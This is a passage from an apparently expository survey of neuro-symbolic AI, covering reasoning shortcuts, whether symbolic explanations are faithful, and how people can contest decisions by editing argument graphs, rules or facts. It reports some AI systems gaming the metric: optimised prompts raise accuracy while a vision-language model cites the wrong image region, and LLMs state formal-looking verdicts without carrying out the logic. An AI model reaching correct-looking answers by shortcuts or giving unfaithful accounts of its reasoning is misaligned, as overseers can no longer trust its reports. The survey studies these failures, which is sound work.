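This is a deliberately weak version of a standard test. The standard test supplies the correct sum as a number, which rules out the all-zero solution but may leave others. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) considers a training set with only two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A network that reads 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 gets both sums right (3 + 6 and 1 + 4). Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 removes every shortcut, because the first forces the network to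 read 5 correctly and the other digits then follow from the remaining sums. Well-chosen examples can help when the rule distinguishes between the facts, as addition does, but they can't help with the car's rule, which treats pedestrians and red lights alike.

### When pretrained models have the same problem

A pretrained model such as Gemini has learned how people use the words "pedestrian" and "red light" before anybody connects it to a program. It can still misread a picture, as it did with the cylinder. But if nobody adjusts the model to fit the program's decisions, nothing makes it favour misreadings that happen to produce the right decision.

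Stein and colleagues compared prompted models with Scallop, a system that trains its network on the program's final answers. They looked at questions that Scallop answered correctly and the prompted system answered wrongly. Scallop had read the facts correctly in only 14% of these cases in CLEVR, and in none in CLUTRR, a collection of questions about family relationships. In one CLUTRR case, the prompted model extracted the true facts, but the program could not derive the answer from them. Scallop reached the right answer by inventing the fact that Benjamin was Timothy's son.

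These cases make up only part of each dataset, so the percentages do not show how often Scallop misread facts overall. The best prompted system was more accurate than the best trained one by 15 percentage points on CLEVR and 39 on CLUTRR, but less accurate by 11 to 31 points on three other datasets. Newer models would probably narrow those gaps.

A similar problem can arise when developers tune a pretrained model, or only its instructions, to get more final answers right. In *VISIONSI*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language models whose weights stayed fixed. A program called GEPA rewrote the models' instructions and kept the versions that gave more correct answers. The models also had to draw boxes around the parts of the image relevant to each question.

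Across three models, GEPA raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points. Much of this improvement did not depend on seeing the image better, since 3.8 points of it remained when Jin and colleagues blurred the images. One question was what an articulated bus was made of. With the original instructions, the model answered "metal" and drew a box that overlapped well with the bus. With GEPA's instructions, it gave the same answer but drew the box around a bicycle. The new instructions contained "metal" as an example answer to questions about materials, and the model kept giving that answer however much the image was blurred. The cause is similar to that of a reasoning shortcut, but the two are not quite the same because the boxes are reported evidence and not always inputs to the answer.

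SCOPE also meets the conditions for shortcuts. Its developers have labels only for final verdicts, and an LLM rewords the narrow questions when verdicts are wrong. A reworded question could therefore improve the verdicts while matching its policy clause less closely. To guard against this, Mazza and Levi require each revision to be justified by the policy's text, and they generate new test cases where a question and its clause may disagree. Without the new cases, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 percentage points on three of the four tasks. These safeguards seem sensible, but the accuracy figures are for verdicts, which can be right even if some answers to the narrow questions are wrong.

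### What labels, corrections and questions can do

The most direct remedy is to label some of the facts. In the car example, suppose developers label pictures that show only a pedestrian, and the network learns to classify them correctly. It can still classify each of the other two situations in any of three ways, so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 8. Also labelling pictures that show only a red light reduces the number to 2, because there are still two ways the network could misclassify pictures that show both. Developers would have to label all three situations to remove every shortcut. Ten yes-or-no facts have 1,024 possible combinations, and few organisations could label examples of them all.

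Processing each object separately helps prevent shortcuts, because the network can then apply what it learned about a pedestrian in one picture to a pedestrian in another. The method in *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) needs only a handful of labelled examples and classifies new inputs by how closely they resemble those examples. According to Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, this method and full labelling of the facts both prevented shortcuts in tests with digits and simple shapes, but neither did so on a dataset of real driving scenes. Developers can also add a rule that a light can't be red and green at once, which stops the network from reporting a pedestrian as a red light when the real light is green.

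Correcting individual facts is of limited use against shortcuts. If a passenger changes "red light" to "pedestrian", the car still stops, so the passenger has little reason to make the correction, and the error remains until somebody reuses the network under a different rule. Corrections are more useful if developers also use them as labels for further training.

Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by choosing which ones to ask people for. One method trains several networks that all make correct decisions but are encouraged to read the facts differently. One may mistake pedestrians for red lights and another may mistake red lights for pedestrians, while all of them give the same output for green lights. The differences show which facts the training data do not determine, so people can label those first. A single network's confidence is a poor basis for choosing labels because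 it tends to be very high even for facts affected by a shortcut.

Misread facts can also cause a system to learn the wrong program. In *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*, Barnaby, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a user who wants to count the entries above $5 in a handwritten ledger. The user gives an example with four digits and says that the answer is 2. The first digit is a 3 and the last a 7, but the second could be 0 or 8 and the third 6 or 9. If the network reads the second digit as 8, the correct program counts three entries above $5, and an ordinary learning system would reject it because the user's answer was 2.

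Barnaby and colleagues' system, SmartLabel, keeps all the plausible readings of each digit. The correct program could then return 2 or 3, so it remains a candidate, but so do several wrong programs, such as one that counts digits below 4. SmartLabel asks the question whose answer will eliminate the most programs in the worst case. Here it asks about the second digit. When the user says that it is 0, SmartLabel can eliminate a program that counts only 7s and 8s, because that program now returns 1. Asking whether the third digit was 6 or 9 was not guaranteed to eliminate any candidates. SmartLabel continues, sometimes by asking for a new example, until the remaining programs all behave the same way.

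SmartLabel found the right program in 98% of 112 tasks, after an average of 4.9 rounds of questions, while earlier methods found it in at most 65%. But the finished program still relies on the network, which can misread new pages of the ledger.

### The argument that symbolic explanations are faithful by construction

Stein and colleagues say that the program in such a system offers a faithful explanation of its output. The argument is that the symbolic part computes the decision and people can read it, so reading it shows why the system made the decision, with none of the doubts that surround an LLM's account of itself.

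The first premise is false for some systems that appear to satisfy it. Wang and colleagues found that LLMs often report formal-looking verdicts without carrying out the logic. In some of the argumentation systems, an LLM gives the final answer. Other systems use rules only during training, to penalise a network for breaking them, so the rules play no part when the network makes a decision, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them. Marra and colleagues prefer to keep the symbolic part running when decisions are made, partly because people can then inspect how each fact contributed.

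A less obvious failure occurs when the symbolic part does compute the decision but its inputs contain more information than their names suggest. A concept bottleneck model usually passes on a score, such as 0.91 for "young", and small differences in the score can carry other information. Debole and colleagues call this leakage and illustrate it with a model that classifies photographs of celebrities as male or female, in which the score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. The person may really be young, so the stated concept is correct, but youth did not affect the verdict. To detect leakage, Debole and colleagues test whether the model's scores for the concepts least related to the verdict predict it better than the true labels for those concepts do. Passing on only a yes or a no leaves much less room for leakage.

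The second premise may not hold, because a program can be too long to follow or written in a form that few people understand. Barnaby and colleagues developed their questions partly because many users lack the programming knowledge to check a program by reading it. Marra and colleagues call these systems interpretable by design only if the symbolic reasoning is not too complex and its terms have the same meaning in the network as they do for people. Reasoning shortcuts violate the second condition. In the shortcut system, for example, the term "red light" is easy to read but means "red light or pedestrian".

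Even when both premises hold, the conclusion is too broad. Reading the symbolic part shows how the decision followed from the facts but, as Marra and colleagues point out, not how the network arrived at those facts. The trace in the CLEVR example explains why the program answered "rubber" given a rubber cylinder, but not why Gemini took the cylinder for rubber. The same limit applies to the unexplained scores in an argument graph and to the rules in a mistranslated policy.

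Formal proofs have this limit too. Somebody could prove that the ambulance always stops when the predicate "pedestrian" is true. The proof would be correct, but the ambulance would still drive towards a pedestrian whom the network had classified as a red light.

### Checking a fact without knowing how the network read it

A defender of these systems can reply that people don't need to know how the network read a fact if they can check the fact itself. A customer with a boarding pass can prove that they travelled without knowing why the network recorded that they didn't. Checking facts can also expose a shortcut in an individual case. If a car's recorded reason for stopping is "red light" on a road without traffic lights, the passenger can see that the reason is wrong, even if all the car's decisions have been correct.

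The reply is strong when the facts are definite and somebody has evidence about them. Suppose a lender refuses loans to applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income, and a network reads both amounts from the application. A sentence about religion in the application could influence the network, but the program receives only the two amounts. If both are correct, the refusal follows from the lender's rule. Religion can change the result only if the network gets at least one amount wrong, and the applicant can prove that error with a payslip or a loan statement. Applicants lack this protection when an LLM makes the whole decision, because it may rely on facts it does not cite.

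People are less able to check facts that are hard to observe. Stein and colleagues tested this with a program that identifies plants from the edge, shape and texture of a leaf. They showed people leaves that Scallop had classified correctly and a prompted Gemini had not, and asked whether Scallop had read these features correctly. Most of the responses disagreed with Scallop about the edge (58.8%) and the shape (60.0%). But people also agreed little with one another. Their Cohen's kappa (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance) was 0.32 for the edge, 0.34 for the shape and only 0.05 for the texture. A photograph may not show whether a leaf is glossy or smooth, just as the picture of the green cylinder did not clearly show its material.

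People also need a reason to check the facts. They usually dispute decisions that go against them, so a shortcut can go unnoticed when the decisions are correct. To find shortcuts, an organisation would also have to check the facts behind a sample of its correct decisions before it changes the rules or reuses the network elsewhere.

Vague facts are the hardest to check. For example, a payslip can't prove that an applicant's circumstances are stable. If the network outputs "no", the applicant can see exactly which fact led to the refusal but can only offer a different opinion about it.

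## Changing a decision by editing scores, arguments or rules

An applicant who disputes a network's assessment of whether their circumstances are stable can offer only a different opinion. In an argument graph, people can enter such an opinion as a new score or argument, and the formula then recalculates the decision.

### What the formula guarantees

Freedman and colleagues proved two properties of DF-QuAD, the formula that ArgLLMs normally use. First, if nothing else changes, raising the base score of an argument for the claim never lowers the claim's final strength, and raising the base score of an argument against the claim never raises it. Second, the same holds for adding a new argument for or against the claim.

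The proof follows the change along the path from the edited argument to the claim. Strengthening a supporter can't weaken the argument it supports, and strengthening an attacker can't strengthen the argument it attacks. Each attack on the path therefore reverses the direction of the change, so an even number of attacks leaves the direction the same. Adding an argument has the same effect as raising its score from 0.

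In the Kepler example with a root score of 0.5, the supporter has a score of 0.85, the attacker 0.70 and the claim a strength of 0.575. Suppose a reader thinks that past controversy is weak evidence of a ban, and cuts the supporter's score to 0.60. The attacker is now stronger by 0.10:

0.5 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.60) = 0.45

In one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a user lowers an attacking argument's score from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning is fallacious. This changes the label from false to true, which is correct.

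The properties guarantee the direction of a change, but the change may be too small to alter the label. If the LLM had estimated the root score at 0.71, the same edit to the Kepler graph would leave the claim at 0.64, and it would still be labelled true. The reader would have to cut the supporter's score to about 0.40 to reverse the label.

The guarantee also requires a tree, in which each argument has only one path to the claim. If an argument strengthens the claim along one path and weakens it along another, raising the argument's score could raise or lower the claim's score. The proof therefore doesn't cover graphs like ArgRAG's, where passages support and contradict each other as well as the claim.

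### Edits that have no effect

A strength that "never falls" can still stay the same. Suppose a claim has a root score of 0.5, one supporter with a strength of 0.6 and two attackers with strengths of 1 and 0.7. The attackers' combined strength is 1 − (0 × 0.3), or 1, and the claim's strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.3. If somebody proves that the second attacker is false and removes it, the combined strength is still 1 and the claim stays at 0.3. The objection was justified but had no effect on the claim's strength, even though DF-QuAD satisfies both properties here.

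Freedman and colleagues mention in a footnote that arguments stop affecting a claim whose strength is 0 or 1. The example shows that an edit can also fail when the claim's strength is between 0 and 1.

A stricter version of the properties requires the claim's strength to move in the right direction, so it cannot stay the same. Freedman and colleagues show that quadratic energy satisfies this version and DF-QuAD does not. Under quadratic energy, removing the false attacker raises the claim in the example from 0.23 to 0.43, which is still below the threshold, so the person who removed it would still have lost. There are exceptions at the ends of the scale. For example, a claim with a root score of 0 stays at 0 until its supporters outweigh its attackers. In their tests, quadratic energy was only slightly less accurate than DF-QuAD.

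### Working backwards from a desired outcome

Someone who wants a different outcome may not know which number to change. In Yin and colleagues' method, the person specifies the strength they want, and an algorithm finds edits that produce it. The algorithm changes the weights of the links between arguments and keeps the base scores fixed. As in Qnt-Arg, these weights represent relevance.

Yin and colleagues first work out which strengths a claim can have. Its strength is highest when every support link has a weight of 1 and every attack link has a weight of 0. It is lowest when the claim's attackers get full weight, its supporters get none, and the links further out are set to make those attackers as strong as possible. Every strength between the two is also possible, so with a root score of 0.5, link weights alone could give the Kepler claim any strength from 0.15 to 0.925.

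The algorithm then changes each weight by a tiny amount and measures how much the claim's strength changes. It adjusts all the weights in proportion to these effects and repeats this until the claim's strength is within 0.01 of the target. It reached the target in every randomly generated graph that Yin and colleagues tried, usually in seconds. However, they always chose a target halfway between the lowest and highest possible strengths, so a solution existed each time.

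In their example of a film recommendation, the film has a rating of 0.827 and a user wants 0.3. Removing the link from acting, the most influential one, lowers the rating only to 0.802. The published sensitivities imply that no choice of link weights could bring it below about 0.78. The user would have to change something else, such as the film's own base score.

An algorithm like this could show a person that no change in relevance would reverse a decision, which would save them a pointless appeal. But it searches for weights that produce the requested result without checking whether they are reasonable. To bring the Kepler claim down to 0.45, it could reduce the weight of the supporter's link to 0.71, or reduce the weights of both links by larger amounts, regardless of what happened to Kepler's books.

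### Changing one case or all later ones

*ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a website where people can edit an ArgLLM's graph. Each argument has a slider for its score and buttons for adding supporting or attacking arguments. Users can also upload a PDF for the LLM to draw on, or object in a chat window, and the system turns their message into an argument. An LLM decides where that new argument belongs in the graph, and the formal guarantee applies only after that step.

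ArgLLM-App handles one yes-or-no question from one user at a time, and the user's edits apply only to that question. If the user corrects an argument about Kepler and then asks about Galileo, the LLM writes a new graph and may repeat the mistake.

In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) propose ArgEval, a system that keeps its arguments and reuses them in later cases. They call a method globally contestable if correcting it in one case can improve its results on other cases of the same kind. This is a weak requirement, because it is met if only some corrections help. Harmful corrections also carry over to later cases, since the system reuses the changed arguments.

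ArgEval prepares its graphs before it receives any patient's data. An LLM reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. For each treatment, it writes arguments for and against, gives each argument a base score and states when it applies. It then turns each of these conditions into a formal test, such as "age is at least 65".

For each new patient, an LLM reads the case description and fills in a form with the facts needed to check the conditions. Ordinary code then removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any arguments attached to it. DF-QuAD calculates each treatment's strength from the remaining arguments.

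One test patient is an 85-year-old man with glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, in the thalamus, which lies deep in the brain. The published graph for surgery has two supporters with scores of 0.80, and both apply only if surgeons can safely remove the tumour. It has an attacker of 0.88 that applies if the tumour involves a critical part of the brain, and another of 0.70 for patients aged 65 or over. If the form correctly records that removal is unsafe and that a critical area is involved, both supporters disappear and both attackers remain:

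Combined attackers: 1 − 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.964

Surgery: 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.964 = 0.018

ArgEval therefore advises against surgery. A doctor who disagrees can make a local correction by changing a fact on this patient's form, or a global one by changing an argument, a score or a condition in the shared graph.

### The glioblastoma test

Dejl and colleagues used four published guidelines, in which the LLM found 179 treatments. For the test, they kept nine that at least three of the guidelines mentioned and that were not combinations of other treatments. An LLM wrote short descriptions of 360 invented patients, one for each combination of four ages, three results for a tumour marker, five levels of general fitness, three tumour locations and two sexes, although sex should make no difference to the treatment.

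An algorithm labelled each treatment for each patient as recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended. An oncologist helped write the algorithm's rules and reviewed them. The main measure was the match rate, the share of the 3,240 scores that fitted their labels. Dejl and colleagues ran 16 variants of ArgEval, using two small open-weight LLMs. They compared these variants with asking the LLMs directly for a score and with an ArgLLM that wrote a new graph for every patient and treatment.

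| Method | Match rate, gpt-oss-20b | Match rate, Qwen3-30B | Millions of tokens read | Millions of tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scores each treatment directly | 0.88 | 0.86 | 17–18 | 5–7 |
| ArgLLM for each patient and treatment | 0.84–0.87 | 0.82–0.86 | 78–96 | 20–26 |
| ArgEval, root fixed at 0.5 | 0.69–0.85 | 0.79–0.88 | 0.9–4.1 | 0.6–2.0 |
| ArgEval, estimated root | 0.44–0.69 | 0.63–0.77 | 0.9–4.5 | 0.6–2.3 |

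An LLM's cost depends largely on how many tokens (words and parts of words) it processes. ArgEval needs far fewer tokens because the LLM writes the arguments once and then only fills in the forms. Its best variant matched 88.2% of the labels, slightly more than either LLM did directly. But match rates ranged from 44% to 88% across variants, probably because any fault in a shared graph affects every patient to whom it applies. An organisation would need labelled cases to find out whether its variant was a good one.

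The match rate is also lenient because the score ranges for the labels overlap. A score from 0.5 to 1 matches "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 matches "maybe recommended" and 0 to 0.5 matches "not recommended", so a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. Dejl and colleagues chose overlapping ranges to reflect uncertainty in medicine. ArgEval with a fixed root gives exactly 0.5 whenever no argument applies to the patient. This may partly explain why fixing the root gave the higher match rate in all eight comparisons, the reverse of the result in the original ArgLLM tests. Dejl and colleagues' explanation is that a treatment with a high root score can still be wrong for a particular patient.

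A second measure avoids this problem by comparing a system's ranking of the treatments with the ranking implied by the labels. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. ArgEval's variants scored between 0.85 and 0.98, while the two LLMs answering directly scored 0.95 and 0.96.

### A correction made from one patient

To test global contestation, Dejl and colleagues took a variant of middling quality, with a match rate of 0.80, and looked at its scores for the 85-year-old man. The variant correctly favoured a short course of radiotherapy totalling 40 gray. But it gave a score of 0.51 to both surgery and a longer course of 60 gray, neither of which suited him, and ranked them above a suitable drug, temozolomide.

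For the 60-gray course, four supporters with scores of 0.93, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.87 outweighed two attackers with scores of 0.85 and 0.80. Dejl and colleagues reduced all four supporters to 0.75 and raised the attackers to 0.97 and 0.90. DF-QuAD gives these results:

| | Supporters combined | Attackers combined | Strength of 60-gray course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.9999 | 0.9700 | 0.5150 |
| After | 0.9961 | 0.9970 | 0.4995 |

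Six edits moved the strength by less than 0.02. They fixed the label because the strength went from just above 0.5 to just below it. When one side has several strong arguments, their combined strength is so close to 1 that no single argument matters much. If a doctor had refuted the strongest supporting argument and removed it, the strength would have fallen only from 0.515 to 0.514.

The surgery recommendation was wrong because the patient's form did not state that a tumour in the thalamus made surgery unsafe. The graph already contained the right objections, but the LLM did not infer this. When Dejl and colleagues added it to the descriptions of two items on the form, the strength of surgery fell from 0.51 to 0.02. No theorem guarantees that this kind of edit will work, because the LLM must interpret the new description as intended.

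Across all 360 patients, the two corrections raised the match rate from 0.80 to 0.88 and the ranking score from 0.965 to 0.978. The corrected variant beat every other method that used the same LLM, though it matched only about three more of the 3,240 labels than the LLM did directly.

The result shows that a correction prompted by one patient can help many others, but this was easier in the test than it would be in a hospital. A third of the constructed patients have a tumour in the thalamus and another third have one in the brainstem, and the new wording names both locations. Clearer descriptions could therefore correct up to 240 surgery scores, and the total improvement was about 250 labels. Dejl and colleagues do not report how much each correction contributed. Real patients vary in many more ways, so one clarification would probably apply to fewer of them.

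The exercise was also done only once, on a variant chosen because it had room to improve. The people making the edits knew the patient's correct labels and understood the formula. A doctor who knows the right treatment might not know that they have to change six scores to obtain it, and a patient would know neither.

### Correcting code, a rule or a fact

The 60-gray correction changed how much the arguments count for every patient who meets their conditions, including younger ones. If the objection is that the longer course is too hard on elderly patients, a more precise edit would add an age limit to the conditions of the supporting arguments. The graph for a 50-year-old would then stay the same. Reviewers made a similar repair to Ryanair's refund policy when they added the missing exception for denied boarding to a general rule.

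Editing a logical rule usually has a sharper effect than editing a score. Once the exception is in place, the general rule against refunds no longer applies to anyone who was denied boarding, however many other arguments there are. A solver can also show the editor what the change does by constructing a case whose outcome differs under the old and new rules. However, a rule cannot give an objection some weight without making it decisive.

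Weighted rules fall in between. Changing the weight of a CLIPPER rule changes the total by the same amount for everyone the rule covers, however many other rules apply. The total can't get stuck near 1 as a DF-QuAD score does, but the change may still be too small to reverse the decision.

*IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies the same approach to an LLM's judgements. The LLM lists the factors that matter to a decision and describes in words how likely the outcome is under different combinations of them. A form of logistic regression turns these descriptions into weights that people can edit. In the paper's loan example, setting the weight of credit history to zero raises the probability of approval from 21.6% to 52.3%. The formula also has weights for pairs of factors, so excluding credit history completely requires setting the weights of all pairs that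 include it to zero as well.

He and colleagues report that such edits removed a factor from the calculation completely. Prompting was less reliable, because a factor could still influence an LLM's predictions after the LLM was told to ignore it. But editing the formula guarantees only that the formula ignores the factor. An LLM still reads the other factors from the application, and the applicant's credit history could affect how it reads them.

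Correcting a misread fact is the simplest edit, and usually the safest, because evidence can settle whether it is right. Even so, a true correction can make a decision worse if other facts are also wrong. Suppose a lender refuses applicants whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income:

| | Monthly income | Debt payments | Share of income | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True figures | €3,000 | €1,300 | 43% | Refuse |
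| Figures the network read | €2,000 | €850 | 43% | Refuse |
| After correcting income only | €3,000 | €850 | 28% | Approve |

The two mistakes cancelled out until the applicant corrected one. Applicants have an incentive to send the payslip but not to mention the missing debt.

Something similar happens in concept bottleneck models, where people correct the features a network detects in an image. *When Lower Harm Misleads* (Lai, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that correcting only some of the wrong concepts can make a prediction worse than correcting none would. Corrections can also have very little effect. In an experiment reported in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only 12 of the experts' changes to concepts altered the model's prediction.

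### Edits that are mistaken or self-interested

DF-QuAD and quadratic energy let a dispute change the outcome, but their formal properties don't show whether the edit is justified. Raising the score of a false argument strengthens the claim just as much as raising the score of a true one, so the edit has to be justified separately.

A self-interested user can change a decision by adding several weak arguments. Suppose a loan application has a root score of 0.5 and one attacking argument, a recent default, with a strength of 0.80. The applicant adds five weak supporting arguments, such as being punctual or having lived in the same town for years, and gives each a modest score of 0.3, so no single score looks dishonest. Under DF-QuAD, the five combine to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83, and the application passes with a strength of 0.516.

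Honest users can also write inaccurate rules, and may prefer them to more accurate ones. In *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026), 14 university students wrote and edited decision rules for predicting incomes, house prices and heart disease. They could see how accurate their rules were and had a more accurate set of guideline rules to start from, but most preferred rules that reflected their own reasoning. One explained that "the more I focused on accuracy, like, the less I used logic". Many revised their rules repeatedly without reaching satisfactory accuracy, and they often asked for help choosing thresholds. The students were working on unfamiliar subjects, so an oncologist would presumably do better on glioblastoma, but the people affected by a decision are often closer to the students in expertise.

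A mistaken global edit can do more harm than a mistaken local one because it also affects later decisions. If a doctor wrongly lowered the score of an argument for surgery in ArgEval's shared graph, patients the doctor never met could receive worse advice. It would therefore make sense to apply an edit to the current case first, and to change the shared graph only after someone else has reviewed the edit.

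*Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) shows one way a review could work in a chat system that draws an argument graph for each answer. Users can edit the arguments but not the score of the claim itself, which prevents them from entering the verdict they want. The system recalculates the graph at once, but when the user submits the edits, the LLM must either adopt them or justify keeping its original graph.

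In the paper's example, a researcher asks whether to accept a fourth peer-review request that month, and the initial rating for accepting in the graph is 40%. The researcher raises the score of an argument about having enough capacity from 0.60 to 0.90, which raises the rating to 52%. After reading the researcher's note, the LLM adopts the edit and drops an objection about other commitments, and the rating rises to 63%.

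The researcher knows best how busy they are, so the LLM was right to defer to them. But the LLM would have had just as little basis for checking an applicant's statement that their circumstances were stable. Letting the LLM make the final decision also removes the guarantee, because it can reject a sound objection. The user is then back to trying to persuade an LLM by prompting it. Nowak and colleagues have not yet tested whether the graphs help people find errors, or whether the LLM judges that check each new graph agree with human judges.

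Making a system resist bad edits can also make it resist good ones. Lai and colleagues studied models that classify breast ultrasound images using features that a doctor can correct, such as the shape of a lump's margin. They compared ordinary training on corrected examples with training that concentrates on the corrections with the worst results. When both models started from the same predictions, the second kind of training reduced the harm from corrections, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced their benefit by more. Rejecting every edit would also prevent harm from edits, so an organisation should count the good corrections it rejects as well as the bad ones.

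Testing an edit on past cases gives a reviewer better evidence than the edit alone. RuleChef accepts a change to its rules only if the results on held-back examples meet a set standard. ArgEval could do the same with little compute, because rerunning its formula after a score changes requires no LLM. Changing the form's descriptions takes more compute, since an LLM has to read every past case again.

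An average is a poor way to judge such a test. On ArgEval's 3,240 labels, an edit that harmed ten patients with a rare combination of features would lower the match rate by only 0.3 percentage points, and a small improvement elsewhere could hide that drop. A reviewer would learn more from a list of every case whose decision changed, and could read each case if there were few.

Past cases can also mislead if the old decisions were wrong in the same way as the rule. Suppose a lender has always treated gaps in employment as a bad sign, and an applicant who took time off to care for a parent asks it to drop that rule. If the lender tests the edit against its earlier decisions, the edit will look like a mistake because it gives different results. Testing it against repayment records would be fairer, but the lender has none for the people it refused.

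## What gives a person grounds to have a decision reversed

Only the lender can drop its rule about employment gaps, so the applicant has to persuade the lender, a regulator or a court that the refusal was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability from the applicant's position, as giving people information they can use as a basis for demanding a reversal. They distinguish the evidence needed to start a review, which only has to show a serious possibility of error, from the evidence needed to overturn the decision, and their definition requires only the first. Even that evidence can be hard to get, because the applicant has to find the error and the lender may not want it found.

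An explanation may not give a person the evidence they need to have a decision reversed. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) gives the example of a person who learns that their risk score was 0.73 but can't verify the score or test what would change it. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Of the 120 that had ended, claimants with at least some evidence of how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those with none succeeded in 1 of 11.

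Stewart warns that this gap almost certainly reflects which cases people bring and pursue. The definitions also contribute to it, since a borderline case counted as having some evidence if the claimants could make a specific, testable claim about the system. Even with full access to evidence, all six cases against online platforms failed because a US law, Section 230, protected the platforms from liability.

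### Why an explanation rarely proves a decision wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, judge decisions by the decision maker's own standards. A lender wants to approve people who will repay. It can't observe the future, so it approves people whose probability of repayment is above a threshold that it has chosen. A refusal is wrong by this standard if:

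probability of repayment, given the applicant's true details > threshold

The lender's model can get this wrong because it estimates the probability badly or uses incorrect details. Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether three common kinds of explanation can prove such an error.

A counterfactual explanation names a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on German credit records and found a refused applicant who had asked to borrow 1,344. The tree would have approved a request for 1,382. This looks absurd, since a larger loan should be harder to get. (The tree was deliberately overfitted. It was right about 68.0% of test applicants, when approving everybody would have been right about 70%.)

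But the absurdity doesn't prove that the refusal was wrong. In a slightly adapted version of their counterexample, the threshold is 50% and the model wrongly doubles low probabilities. One applicant has a true probability of 20%, which the model estimates at 40%, so the lender refuses. A very similar applicant has a true probability of 26%, which the model estimates at 52%, so the lender approves. The refused applicant can show that the lender treated two similar people differently, but the mistake was approving the other applicant, and correcting it would not help the refused one.

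LIME, another common method, fits a simple weighted sum to the model's outputs for inputs close to the applicant's. For the same German applicant, it gave the requested amount a positive weight, which again conflicts with common sense. If common sense is right and the weighted sum fits closely enough, some of the model's nearby estimates must be wrong. Those errors may not change any decision, since an estimate of 80% instead of 60% still leads to approval.

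An anchor is a set of conditions under which the model almost always gives the same decision to similar people. One anchor in the German data combined a loan of more than 31.5 months with certain types of current account, and the model refused all 83 training applicants who met both conditions. Freiesleben and colleagues compared this anchor with a rule that people with long loans and certain levels of savings should be approved. Ten training applicants met the conditions of both the anchor and the rule, so if the rule is right, the model was wrong to refuse those ten. The model could still be right to refuse an applicant who meets the anchor's conditions but lacks the savings.

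This anchor came directly from a decision tree with only three levels, so it described the tree's decision exactly. Even a perfectly faithful explanation from a readable model may therefore not show whether the decision was correct.

An applicant who did have the savings would have a much stronger case, because the savings rule would then require approval. They would still have to show that the rule is right, which is difficult because a lending rule is usually only a rule of thumb. A rule in an airline's refund policy, however, is the airline's own commitment, so a passenger who proves that the airline denied them boarding has grounds for a refund without showing anything about the model.

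### When a counterfactual is enough

Freiesleben and colleagues set aside discrimination, where a counterfactual can give a person much stronger grounds for contesting a decision. Huang and Grote give the example "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview". If only race was changed, this can be sufficient grounds, because the employer may not use race even if it improves predictions.

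In one example, Kenji is turned down for a job he would have got with one more year of experience. He would also have got it if he were white. Programs that generate counterfactuals usually look for the smallest change, which here is the extra year. That explanation may help Kenji with his next application, but it conceals his grounds for contesting this decision. The employer is also unlikely to volunteer the explanation about race, and could choose whichever explanation suits it best.

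Checking one characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. Changing only an applicant's race or only their sex might make no difference, while changing both reverses the decision. With three yes-or-no characteristics there are seven combinations of changes to test, and with ten there are 1,023. If the rules are code, a reader can check whether any condition uses race or sex, although a postcode can still act as a proxy for race.

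Arcuschin and colleagues could test the effect of religion on loan decisions in this way because they had access to the models, which applicants normally don't have. Huang and Grote, Stewart, and Freiesleben and colleagues all propose letting people submit a limited number of altered inputs and see the results. The organisation would not have to reveal how its model works.

### Three kinds of evidence that the decision was wrong

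Freiesleben and colleagues argue that three other kinds of evidence can justify a reversal. One is predictive multiplicity, in which models that are about equally accurate overall disagree about a particular person. This can happen because developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as which random seed to use.

Suppose a lender trains 100 models in the same way, and 70 refuse an applicant while 30 approve. If the applicant should be refused, 30 models are wrong. If not, 70 are. In general:

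share of models that are wrong ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

At least 30% of the models are therefore wrong about this applicant. The formula applies to a model picked at random, before anyone knows its decision, so the chance that this refusal is wrong may be less than 30%. If the applicant should be refused, only the models that approved are wrong, and the lender's model is right. Still, the disagreement shows that an arbitrary choice may have decided the outcome, which seems a good reason for a person to review the case. Freiesleben and colleagues don't say how many models would have to disagree before a lender should reverse a refusal.

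An applicant has clearer grounds when the lender used incorrect input values, such as court records about somebody else with the same name. If the applicant proves the true values and the lender's own model approves the application with them, the lender can't defend the refusal without questioning its model. To find this out, the applicant needs to see the recorded values and have the model run again with the correct ones.

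The third kind is evidence that the model never used and that should outweigh the evidence it did use. A student accused of cheating could produce drafts, handwritten notes or a version history. Freiesleben and colleagues base their argument on the principle that people should form beliefs from all the available evidence. They also offer a proof that more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the decision maker estimates the probabilities perfectly.

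The proof works only if the threshold is 50%. Suppose a lender requires an 80% probability of repayment, and every applicant appears to have an 85% probability. It approves them all, and 15% of its decisions are wrong. New evidence then shows that half of the applicants have a probability of 95% and half have 75%. The lender now refuses the applicants at 75%, most of whom would have repaid, and 40% of its decisions are wrong. It still does better by its own standard, because an 80% threshold implies that a wrong approval costs four times as much as a wrong refusal. More evidence helps the decision maker, but it can lead to more wrong refusals.

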